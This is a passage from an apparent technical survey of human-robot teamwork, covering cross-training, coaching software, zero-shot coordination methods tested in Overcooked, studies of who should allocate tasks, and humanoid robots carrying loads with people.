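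In the cross-trained teams, the person and the robot moved at the same time 71% more, and the person spent 41% less time idle. People also trusted the robot more and agreed more strongly that it had acted as they wanted. Their descriptions of what the robot should do matched its policy more closely, and the robot's predictions of the person's next action were less uncertain. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the study, also proposes using this uncertainty to detect human errors.

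These gains may come from the person's practice, the robot's better model or both, because the experiment changed them together. Demonstrating an action may also simply teach a robot faster than rating one. The task was small, with three screws, and had no right answer beyond each person's preference. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that, for more complex work, learning a separate model of every person takes many rounds of training, which people can find tedious.

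### Coaches that watch the team

Sports teams have a coach who sees the whole field and calls out advice but does not play. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) describes TIC, software designed for this role. TIC receives the full state of the task but not what each team member intends to do next.

TIC first learns from recordings how members behave when they have a particular intention, such as fetching a certain box. During the task, it uses Bayes' rule to infer their current intentions, $\hat{x}$, from their actions. It then compares the return $g$ that the team can expect with these intentions and with the best possible combination, $x^*$, in the current state $s$. It intervenes only if

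$$g(x^* \mid s) - g(\hat{x} \mid s) > c + \delta$$

where $c$ is the cost of an interruption and $\delta$ is a safety margin against needless ones.

If the pair in the two-device example has agreed to meet at L, a coach that can see which device is urgent needs to speak only when R is urgent. The pair then earns $10 - c/2$ on average, the same as when the human sent that message.

The researchers tested TIC in four scenarios on simulated teams whose members always accepted its advice. A central policy that gave instructions at every step earned the most task reward, but its constant interruptions counted heavily against it. Teams coached by TIC did better than teams without a coach, and TIC interrupted them only occasionally. It achieved this even though it inferred intentions correctly only about 60% of the time in two scenarios and just over 80% in the others.

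### Socratic: a coach for real people

In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built a version for people and tested it on two computer tasks. In the first, a person and a robot teammate load three heavy boxes into a truck. They have to lift each box together, but neither can see far or talk to the other. In the second, they have 30 steps to rescue seven flood victims at three sites. Three victims need only one rescuer, but the other four can be reached only if both teammates work on the same bridge.

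To train the coach, 40 people did each task four times with the robot teammate. As they worked, they labelled the place they were heading for by clicking on it, then watched a replay and corrected any mistakes. The researchers used only 30% of these labels, because labelling is a lot of work.

They then ran a randomised trial with 60 new people, half of whom had the coach. When the coach detected a mismatch, it paused the task, asked the person to reconsider and recommended a destination. The person had to click to continue but could ignore the advice.

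| Task | Score without coach | Score with coach | Interventions per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading boxes (150 minus the time taken) | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| Flood rescue (people saved, out of 7) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The box score already includes a penalty of one step for each interruption, while the rescue score includes none. People rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 for the boxes and 3.3 for the rescue. In the rescue, more people disagreed than agreed that its advice came in time.

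The trial shows that a coach with a full view can help a person who lacks one, but not how much inferring intentions contributed. The coach could see where the robot teammate was and the person often could not, so a simple map showing both positions might have achieved some of the same gain. Each team also had only one person and a robot whose behaviour the researchers had programmed.

### What a coach needs

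A critic needs the full state only during training, whereas a coach needs it while the team is working. Socratic gets the full state from the computer game. In a real workshop, somebody would have to install a reliable link to the coach and sensors that cover the whole task. The coach also needs recordings of how people behave with different intentions, the right reward for judging their plans, and a quick, safe way to interrupt.

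A coach given all this information has as much information as a central planner but not its control, because people can still reject the advice. A robot teammate may have only the information from its own sensors. In the two-device example, a coach limited to the robot's observations could not give useful advice, because the robot cannot see which device is urgent.

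## Working with people the robot has not met

A robot in a home or a hospital will often work with people who took no part in its training. The problem of cooperating well with a new partner from the first encounter is called zero-shot coordination.

### Why a team trained together can fail with a newcomer

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself or with a partner that learns alongside it. Suppose many pairs learn the one-round version of the two-device example in this way, and each pair settles on a fixed meeting place. By chance, half of the pairs choose L and half choose R, and all of them earn 7 on average. If the human from one pair then works with the robot from another, they choose the same device only half the time, so their average reward is

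$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 3.5$$

This is half of what an agreed pair earns, although each agent is still following a policy that was optimal with its old partner.

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go without practising against people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success does not carry over to teamwork. In a two-player competitive game, an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help the agent. With a shared reward, an unexpected move hurts both players. In one of their examples, the agent heads for a reward of 8, the person makes a different choice, and the team earns 1, the worst possible result.

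One remedy is to avoid arbitrary conventions. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. Two players who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever pays less but is the only one that stands out, so both can choose it without agreeing beforehand.

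*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) turns this idea into a training method. It randomly relabels the partner's equivalent options during training, so a convention that depends on the labels stops working:

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{human}},\, \pi_{\text{robot}}} \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(\pi_{\text{human}},\, \phi(\pi_{\text{robot}})) \right]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the two-device example, it swaps L and R in the robot's policy half the time. A fixed meeting place then earns 3.5 on average, while a human who goes to the urgent device earns 5 whichever device the robot chooses. Other-play therefore selects the policy of going to the urgent device, which earns less than a shared agreement on where to meet but more than two agreements that clash.

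The designer has to know which options are equivalent, and even then some conventions remain. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives the example of a two-round lever game in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. The two rules are equally good and neither depends on labels, but a player who repeats will not match a player who switches.

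### Overcooked and the first tests with people

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built to study this problem. Two cooks move around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Both see the whole kitchen, so the main uncertainty is what the other cook will do.

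The five standard kitchens test different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to move around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

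The researchers compared four kinds of agent:

- *Self-play agents* trained with copies of themselves.
- *Population-trained agents* trained with a group of other learning agents.
- *Joint planners* computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first action of their own half, and planned again after seeing what the partner did.
- *Human-aware agents* planned or trained with a model that imitated recordings of people.

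For each kitchen, the researchers split about 16 recorded games played by pairs of people into two sets and trained an imitation model on each. They gave the first model to the human-aware agents and kept the second as a stand-in for a new person. Self-play and population-trained agents did very well with agents like themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first model did considerably better with the stand-in.

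The results for planning were less encouraging. The joint planner's score also dropped sharply with the stand-in, partly because it planned for a partner that moved as fast as possible. The human-aware planner did better only when it was given the exact model of its partner. When it planned with the first imitation model and played with the second, it got stuck in loops, even though both models came from the same collection of games.

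Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three learning agents. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play and population-trained agents. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of those two agents in the rest. The differences were smaller than with the stand-in, perhaps because people, unlike the imitation model, learned to work around an inflexible partner. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents would only go one way around the loop and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

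### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Another possible explanation for Carroll and colleagues' results is that the imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it simply exposes an agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that it accounts for much of the problem.

They trained ten agents separately in each kitchen and measured how well these agents worked with each other, a test known as *cross-play*. They then trained ten more in self-play, but started the practice games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents could not develop a common convention.

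| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting positions more than doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in those two kitchens, so clashing conventions may still play some part.

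A robot needs to cope with both problems. When people put plates on several counters, the agents from the original Overcooked study stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A real kitchen has far more situations that could confuse such a robot.

### Training with varied partners

The most common remedy is to train the robot with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed a simple version called fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each one at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all these saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The separately trained agents follow different conventions, and their early versions stand in for less skilled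 people.

Training with less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones raised FCP teams' deliveries with a learned human stand-in from 4.7 to 10.6 dishes per game. In an online study with 114 people, FCP agents scored higher than self-play agents, population-trained agents and agents trained with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the FCP agents.

FCP relies on its saved agents to cover what people will do, but those agents can all lack the same behaviours. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with simple programs that did only part of the job. One program served soup but never fetched an onion. With this program, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, and FCP agents also kept to serving. Another program filled the pot but never turned on the heat. The self-play agent didn't turn it on either, so it picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never served a soup. An agent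 trained with PopGen's own set of partners put about five onions in the pot with the first program, but served only 0.7 soups per game with the second.

A designer can also train an agent with partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) uses a model of possible partners to generate ones that the agent currently handles badly. When paired with real people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in a complex kitchen, but not significantly higher in Counter Circuit.

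### State blocking

*State blocking* produces varied partners by making parts of the task unattractive to them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, choose a small set $B$ of states and penalise the partner for coming close to them:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \alpha \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - b \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $r$ is the normal reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. If the partner usually walks clockwise around a counter, blocking a state on that route can lead the partner to learn the anticlockwise route. The robot trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but receives only the normal reward and no information about which states are blocked. As training goes on, the method becomes less likely to block states that the task requires, such as the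 one where a cook picks up a plate.

The first test used only programs. Four agents on a grid had to go to four different destinations, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs. With state blocking, the scores were 982 and 957. In Coordination Ring, state blocking had a cross-play score of 316, compared with 175 for the best other method.

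Forty people then played Overcooked with the different agents without knowing which was which. State blocking earned the highest score in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth coordination. It also came first when paired with learned models standing in for people. However, the researchers tuned the method's settings separately for each environment, and repeating this would take extra work in every new workplace.

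### People with preferences of their own

All these training partners try to maximise the task reward, except where a penalty diverts them, but real people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the partners in an FCP pool learned to make onion soup. When the agent trained with them met a person who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the person's pot and ruined the soup.

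Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each training partner its own hidden reward:

$$R_w = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + \dots + w_m n_m$$

Each $n_i$ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and the weight $w_i$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The researchers draw the weights at random, train a partner for each set, and discard partners that behave too much alike. The final agent trains with the rest and some ordinary partners to maximise the task reward.

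Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of behaving is optimal under some hidden reward. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. In practice, success depends on whether the designer has listed the events that people care about.

When the partner was a program that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 and the other methods scored 16 to 23. The researchers also divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. In one with several possible orders, teams with the new agent scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the kitchen with the quick onion soup, only the new agent ever added a needed tomato to a pot of tomato soup. Scores differed little in the two simplest kitchens, which had only onions.

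### Varying the environment

An agent that has practised in one kitchen may memorise its layout. Training in many kitchens makes this harder, but those kitchens have to be chosen. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares choosing them automatically by the agent's score with choosing them by regret, the estimated gap between that score and the best possible one. When a learned model stood in for the human, choosing by score worked better in all five test kitchens.

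Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether training in varied environments removes the need to train with varied partners. In one test, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there, much like choosing a meeting place in the two-device example. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions could handle new positions. But when the partner was also new, they earned about half as much reward as agents trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

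The combined method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains several self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent trains with these partners in many kitchens and also learns to predict the next state. To predict well, it has to learn about what its partner is likely to do.

In the trial, 73 people played with six agents in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. CECP earned significantly more reward than the other five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. CECP also did best with learned stand-ins for people in the five standard kitchens and with other programs in 100 new ones.

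The range of kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed to CECP's advantage, which does not seem to come from more varied partners alone. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently each method's partners behaved in the same situation, CECP's partners scored 0.30, about the same as FCP's (0.31) and well below those of CoMeDi (0.43), another method in the trial.

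### Working out the partner's strategy during play

A robot can also identify its partner's strategy while they work. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a system that learns a set of typical strategies from games between programs. It groups similar ways of playing into $K$ clusters and trains the robot to respond to each. During a game, it predicts the partner's next action under every strategy and gives more weight to the strategies that predicted well:

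$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c \, p_c(a)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of strategy $c$, $p_c(a)$ is the probability it gave to the partner's action $a$, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. The second formula redistributes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all strategies, so no strategy is ever ruled out.

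Suppose there are two strategies, each of which gives its own typical action a probability of 0.9 and the other's 0.1. With $\eta = 1$ and no sharing, a robot that has seen ten actions typical of the first strategy needs to see eleven typical of the second before it switches to the second. With sharing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the second strategy still has a weight of about 0.06 after the first ten actions. Two actions typical of the second strategy raise this weight to 0.80, and the robot switches.

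In tests with 12 unfamiliar programs, TALENTS had the highest average score in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, an agent trained directly with the original partners did better. A weak partner in that kitchen can keep the team from finishing any soup, so the robot gets few rewards to learn from.

In the trial with 119 people, TALENTS earned a significantly higher team score than both alternatives. People trusted it more than the agent trained directly on the original partners, and found the teamwork smoother. The method assumes that a newcomer's behaviour resembles one of the strategies it has learned. If it doesn't, TALENTS can only respond as it would to the closest match.

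The robot may also lose sight of its partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests agents in a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks on opposite sides cannot see each other. All three recipes need both onions and tomatoes, so the robot has to infer the partner's recipe from the contents of the pot and the ingredient the partner goes to fetch.

### Steering the partner

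Some robots try to draw the partner towards a better way of working. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, call their version *influence-based team steering*. They first train a pool of teams with a central critic, and reward agents for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. Next, they train a network to recognise which team in the pool a game most resembles. The robot then earns a bonus when the game starts to look more like those of the better teams:

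$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\, S(m), \qquad \text{bonus} = \max(Q_{t+\Delta} - Q_t,\; 0)$$

Here $p_t(m)$ is how strongly the game so far resembles team $m$, $S(m)$ is that team's score from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ is a small number of steps. Suppose the pool contains two teams with scores of 0.4 and 1. If the resemblance to the better team rises from 0.5 to 0.8, $Q$ rises from 0.7 to 0.88 and the bonus is 0.18.

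Thirty people took part in the trial. Ten played alone with the robot, and the other 20 formed two-person teams that a robot joined. The researchers compared steering with two methods based on varied partners: MEP, which rewards the training partners for behaving differently from each other, and GAMMA, which generates new partners from a learned model. The results with significant differences were:

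| Team and kitchen | Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and a robot, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people and a robot, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

These are four of the twelve comparisons the researchers had planned. In Pipeline, the team has to complete a long chain of steps before it earns any reward, so steering gives the robot useful feedback during training.

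Sheng and Paleja also used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to simulate partners with agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personalities. Steering averaged 187 with these partners, compared with 159 for GAMMA and 134 for MEP. Real people still trusted the robot less than a human teammate. The method also depends on its pool of teams, because the robot has nothing good to steer towards if none of them works in a way that suits people.

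### Policies written as code

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write policies as computer programs. They gave a model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and improve it. They told the model to make the program work with independently written partners. The finished program uses only its own player's observations and memory, and does not call the language model during play.

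The researchers used OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues designed so that varied starting positions would not be enough. It limits what the cooks can see and hides the recipe from some of them. Depending on the kitchen, the cooks must demonstrate the recipe, find a clear way to communicate it, or form a convention during the game. The table shows cross-play scores for programs from separate runs of the same model, alongside the best score from four earlier methods.

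| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Communication, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Communication, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Convention during play, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Convention during play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

General-purpose models made large gains on these problems without a new learning algorithm, which Gessler and colleagues had expected to be necessary. Weaker models did less well. Programs written by different models also worked together better than the earlier methods did. The models may have seen descriptions of the game in their training data, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

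The same approach can use an agreement written in plain language. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. People often agree beforehand on what the hints mean. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points out of 25 with a bot that follows one such set of conventions. When the model received a written description of the conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The best earlier method scored 5.6.

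All the partners in this study were programs, including some trained on games played by people. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the policies are safe or effective with people in the real world.

### Short games, few kitchens and imperfect stand-ins

The recent tests cover a narrow range of conditions:

| Study | People | Kitchens used with people | Length of a game | Other partners |
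|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 60 seconds | Learned stand-ins and other programs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | 200 steps | Learned stand-ins and other programs |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 3 for each team size | 400 steps | Other programs, including language models |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | 3, one per person | 4 minutes | Other programs |
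| Chirra and colleagues | None | – | – | Stand-ins learned from human games and other programs |

A game of one to four minutes can measure a first encounter, but it can't show whether people get used to the robot, become annoyed with it or start relying on it too much. All the human trials took place on a screen, and some adjusted the pace of the game. Sheng and Paleja's game advanced only after every player had chosen an action. TALENTS slowed its agents down because people took only three or four actions a second in a game that allowed ten.

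Learned stand-ins make larger tests practical, but Yu and colleagues found that the Overcooked imitation models reproduced only a small part of what people did in recordings. This may be why hidden-utility self-play did little better than other methods with these models, but much better with some of the scripted partners.

More data can improve a bot that stands in for a human partner. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides Hanabi bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. The bots closely match people in how often they give hints and in how much they know about the cards they play. However, these figures come from games that the bots played with copies of themselves. A bot can match people's averages in such games and still react differently from a person when a new partner does something strange.

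Physical tasks may be even harder. In the object-moving tasks of *Moving Out*, on one map, CoMeDi completed 63% of the task with familiar human stand-ins and 38% with unfamiliar ones. On another map, its result fell from 47% to 26%. A method that learned from recordings of people did better, but its results also fell, from 79% to 71% on the first map and from 60% to 39% on the second.

The recent Overcooked trials mainly compare trained agents with each other. They can show which robot is the best partner, but not whether the person would have been better off without a robot, as people were in PARTNR's trials.

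## Deployment: who decides, and what runs on the robot

The meaning of centralised control in a workplace depends on the size of an action, which could be as small as moving a hand ten centimetres to the left or as large as fetching a box of parts.

### Commanding movements and assigning tasks

A planner that assigns tasks gives a person only their next task, such as fetching a kit of parts, and the person chooses the route, grip and pace. If the planner commanded movements instead, it would have to specify where the person should put their hands and feet, and keep correcting them as they moved.

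A planner that assigns tasks makes far fewer decisions than one that controls body movements. The assembly experiment described below involved 16 jobs and took about nine minutes. In that time, a humanoid's body controller that updates 100 times a second would make more than 50,000 decisions. A person could not carry out that many commands, although motors can. A planner that controlled movements would also need continuous measurements of the person's whole body, whereas one that assigns tasks needs only a list of jobs, an estimate of how long each one takes, and a message when somebody starts or finishes a job.

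Some warehouses already use this kind of planner. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at DHL in which robots direct workers to the right shelf and the workers pick the items.

### Who should allocate the work?

Software can feasibly assign a team's tasks, but people may not want it to. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested this with 24 people in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each person led a team of themselves, a PR2 robot and a human assistant played by an experimenter. The team had to fetch and build eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could do both. Only one team member could use each station at a time, and each kit had to be finished within ten minutes of someone starting to fetch it.

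Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- *Manual:* the participant allocated all the jobs.
- *Semi-autonomous:* the participant chose their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- *Autonomous:* the robot allocated all the jobs.

In all three conditions, a scheduling program called Tercio put the jobs in order and signalled to each team member when to start. The experiment therefore varied only who allocated the jobs.

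A good allocation keeps the largest individual workload as small as possible:

$$\min_{A} \; \max_{k} \; \sum_{j} C_{k,j}\, A_{k,j}$$

Here $C_{k,j}$ is the time that team member $k$ needs for job $j$, and $A_{k,j}$ is 1 if that member gets the job and 0 otherwise. Suppose the team must fetch six kits, and each takes the person 60 seconds and the robot 120. The best split is four kits for the person and two for the robot, and both then finish after 240 seconds. If the person takes a fifth kit, the work takes 300 seconds.

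After choosing an allocation, Tercio simulates the work and checks before each step that the team can still meet the deadlines. In this experiment it tried 25 allocations and kept the best schedule. The schedule fixes the order of the jobs but not their exact times, so people can work faster or slower than expected.

| Who allocated the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
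| The participant and the robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Assembly was significantly faster when the robot allocated the tasks, but more than four fifths of the total time saved was in planning. Participants were writing out such a plan for the first time and might have become quicker with practice.

In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, people were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated everything, and least willing when they had to do so themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. People also rated the condition in which the robot decided highest for how well the team collaborated and how much the robot helped productivity. Their idle time was not significantly related to which condition they preferred.

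Some participants disagreed. One wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested the robot should assign the jobs but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

When people chose their own jobs, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. They also tended to have the robot fetch kits for them rather than for the assistant. Both habits can slow a team down, as the fifth kit does in the example above.

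In a second experiment, a human co-leader replaced the robot. This person worked at the robot's speed and pretended to write out schedules that actually came from Tercio. Participants trusted and liked the human co-leader more than the robot, but their ratings depended much less on who allocated the work. In the semi-autonomous condition, participants now took about 11% less work than Tercio would have given them.

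The participants in the first experiment were mainly students and young professionals, who had no reason to fear losing their jobs to the robot, and they worked with it for only 90 minutes. When the robot allocated the tasks, people also had a better schedule and no planning to do. They may have liked these advantages without wanting to give up control.

### When choosing takes no effort

Later experiments suggest that the effort of planning matters. Merlo and colleagues let people start on an activity instead of writing out an allocation. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred this to a system that assigned the activities, because they felt more in control and found the robot more predictable. Participants completed an average of 8.7 activities when they chose for themselves, compared with exactly seven when the system assigned them, so they again took on more than an even share.

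Tausch and Kluge (2020) compared tasks allocated by a manager, a robot or the participants themselves. *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, by Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, reports that having a say significantly improved people's view of the collaboration. However, *On the manipulation of articulated objects in human-robot cooperation scenarios* (2018) reviews work in which people valued the system's performance above their own freedom when they had to trade one for the other.

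None of these studies exactly repeats the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, so they neither confirm nor refute its result. A plausible reading is that people like to choose their next job but dislike planning everyone's work under time pressure.

### When either partner can lead

Authority need not stay with one partner for the whole task. In the simulated task of Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues, a human and a robot place coloured objects in a pattern that the human has to remember. Each can choose its own next object or assign one to the other. The robot estimates two quantities from the human's actions: $p_f$, how strongly they prefer to follow, and $p_e$, how often they make mistakes. It uses these to calculate the cost of giving a task to either partner:

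$$C_{\text{human}} = t_{\text{human}}\, p_f + c_f\,(1 - p_f), \qquad C_{\text{robot}} = t_{\text{robot}} + c_e\, p_e$$

The times $t$ are how long each partner needs. The penalty $c_f$ applies when the robot gives orders to somebody who would rather lead. The penalty $c_e$ makes the robot more likely to give orders to somebody who makes mistakes, since an order tells them which object is correct. (A further term, omitted here, covers objects that the robot has already assigned.)

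Suppose the human needs 10 seconds and the robot 20, with $c_f = 40$ and $c_e = 20$. For an accurate human who likes to follow ($p_f = 0.9$, $p_e = 0$), the costs are 13 for the human and 20 for the robot, so the robot assigns the task to the human. For an accurate human who likes to lead ($p_f = 0.3$), the costs are 31 and 20, so the robot does the task itself. If that human makes many mistakes ($p_e = 0.8$), the robot's cost rises to 36, which is more than 31, so the robot assigns them the task despite their preference.

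The researchers compared this planner with one that ignored both preference and accuracy. The table shows averages over ten simulated runs with a human who mostly wants to lead:

| Human's error rate | Errors, adaptive robot | Errors, non-adaptive robot | Time, adaptive robot | Time, non-adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 149 s | 141 s |
| 40% | 3.1 | 5.0 | 161 s | 149 s |
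| 80% | 8.5 | 11.4 | 172 s | 200 s |

The adaptive robot always reduced errors, but it saved time only with the most careless human. With the other two humans, respecting their wish to lead slowed the team by about 6 to 8%.

*To Lead or to Follow?* (2024) describes the planner for a later version, which worked with real people. In the main trial, Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues analysed data from 48 participants. The participants had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of 20 coloured blocks, and then received a sheet that left some of the colours uncertain. They built one pattern alone and three with a mobile robot, using a tablet to choose, assign and cancel tasks. The robot could return misplaced blocks on a conveyor belt.

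People reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration when working with the robot than when working alone, and their trust in it grew. Physical demand did not change significantly, probably because the robot was slow and the person still placed most of the blocks. One participant said of the robot, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically, I can compensate for it".

The robot's error correction may explain much of this, since every team with a robot ended up with the correct pattern. Practice may also have helped, because everybody worked alone first. The trial did not include a robot that always led or always followed, so it cannot show how much the adaptation contributed.

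### Evidence from warehouses

Warehouse workers may follow a machine's instructions all day, whereas laboratory tasks last minutes. *In control or under control?* (2026) studies order picking with a robot that either leads the person or follows them. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues report that productivity in the experiment was higher when the person led, and accuracy was higher when the robot led. The better arrangement therefore depends on how much a wrong item costs.

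6 River Systems, which makes warehouse robots that guide workers from task to task, argues that workers slow down if they set their own pace. The company has a commercial interest in this claim. In *Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, de Koster more cautiously concludes that robots working alongside pickers may substantially improve performance if a warehouse deploys them properly.

*Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* describes two warehouse settings in which operators gained more say over decisions. They became more involved in their work, and productivity remained stable. These results concern autonomy at work in general and do not show how the same workers would respond to a robot that assigned them tasks.

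### Carrying a load without a central exchange

When a person and a robot carry a table together, a push by either one reaches the other through the table almost at once. The robot has to respond before it loses its balance, so it has no time to wait for instructions from a remote planner.

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that a humanoid's planning and learning can run on a nearby server because they tolerate the delay, but balance needs fast control on the robot itself. A late message might only stop a wheeled robot, but it could make a humanoid fall over. For fast control, occasional long delays matter more than the average amount of data the network can carry.

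*COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to carry objects using only the sensors in its own body. The robot can detect a push without a force sensor by comparing each joint's actual position with its commanded position. If a joint behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a steady offset of 0.05 radians means that it is resisting a load of 5 newton-metres.

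The training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a general body controller to walk and hold the robot's hands in commanded positions.
2. They put a simulated object in its hands and attached the other end to a moving support that stood in for the person. A "teacher" policy, which also received the object's exact position and velocity, learned to correct the controller's actions.
3. A "student" policy learned to copy the result from the robot's own sensors alone.

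In the third stage, the policy could have ended up imitating decisions based on information it does not have. The joint offsets provide much of this missing information, because a moving object pulls on the robot's arms and changes these offsets.

In simulation, the stand-in for the person had to apply an average horizontal force of 14.6 newtons with COLA as a follower, compared with 19.1 and 19.4 newtons for two alternative designs. COLA's leader mode reduced the force to 12.3 newtons. In this mode, a command sets the robot's speed and direction, so the robot leads the movement without choosing where to go.

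The real robot helped people carry a box, a rod and a stretcher and push a cart. It tended to follow when somebody pulled its hand, but stayed in place when they pushed its torso. In a simulated test, it began to follow only when the force exceeded about 15 newtons, and treated weaker forces as disturbances. A gentle partner might therefore have to pull harder than they would with another person.

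The evidence that people benefit is limited. Twenty-three people rated COLA's smoothness at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for the better of two alternatives, but they had only watched videos. Du and colleagues also give two different figures for the reduction in human effort, 24.7% and 31.47%.

COLA starts with the object already in the robot's hands. *COACT* (2026) extends the task to lifting the object and putting it down, again training the robot with a simulated partner that acts on the same load.

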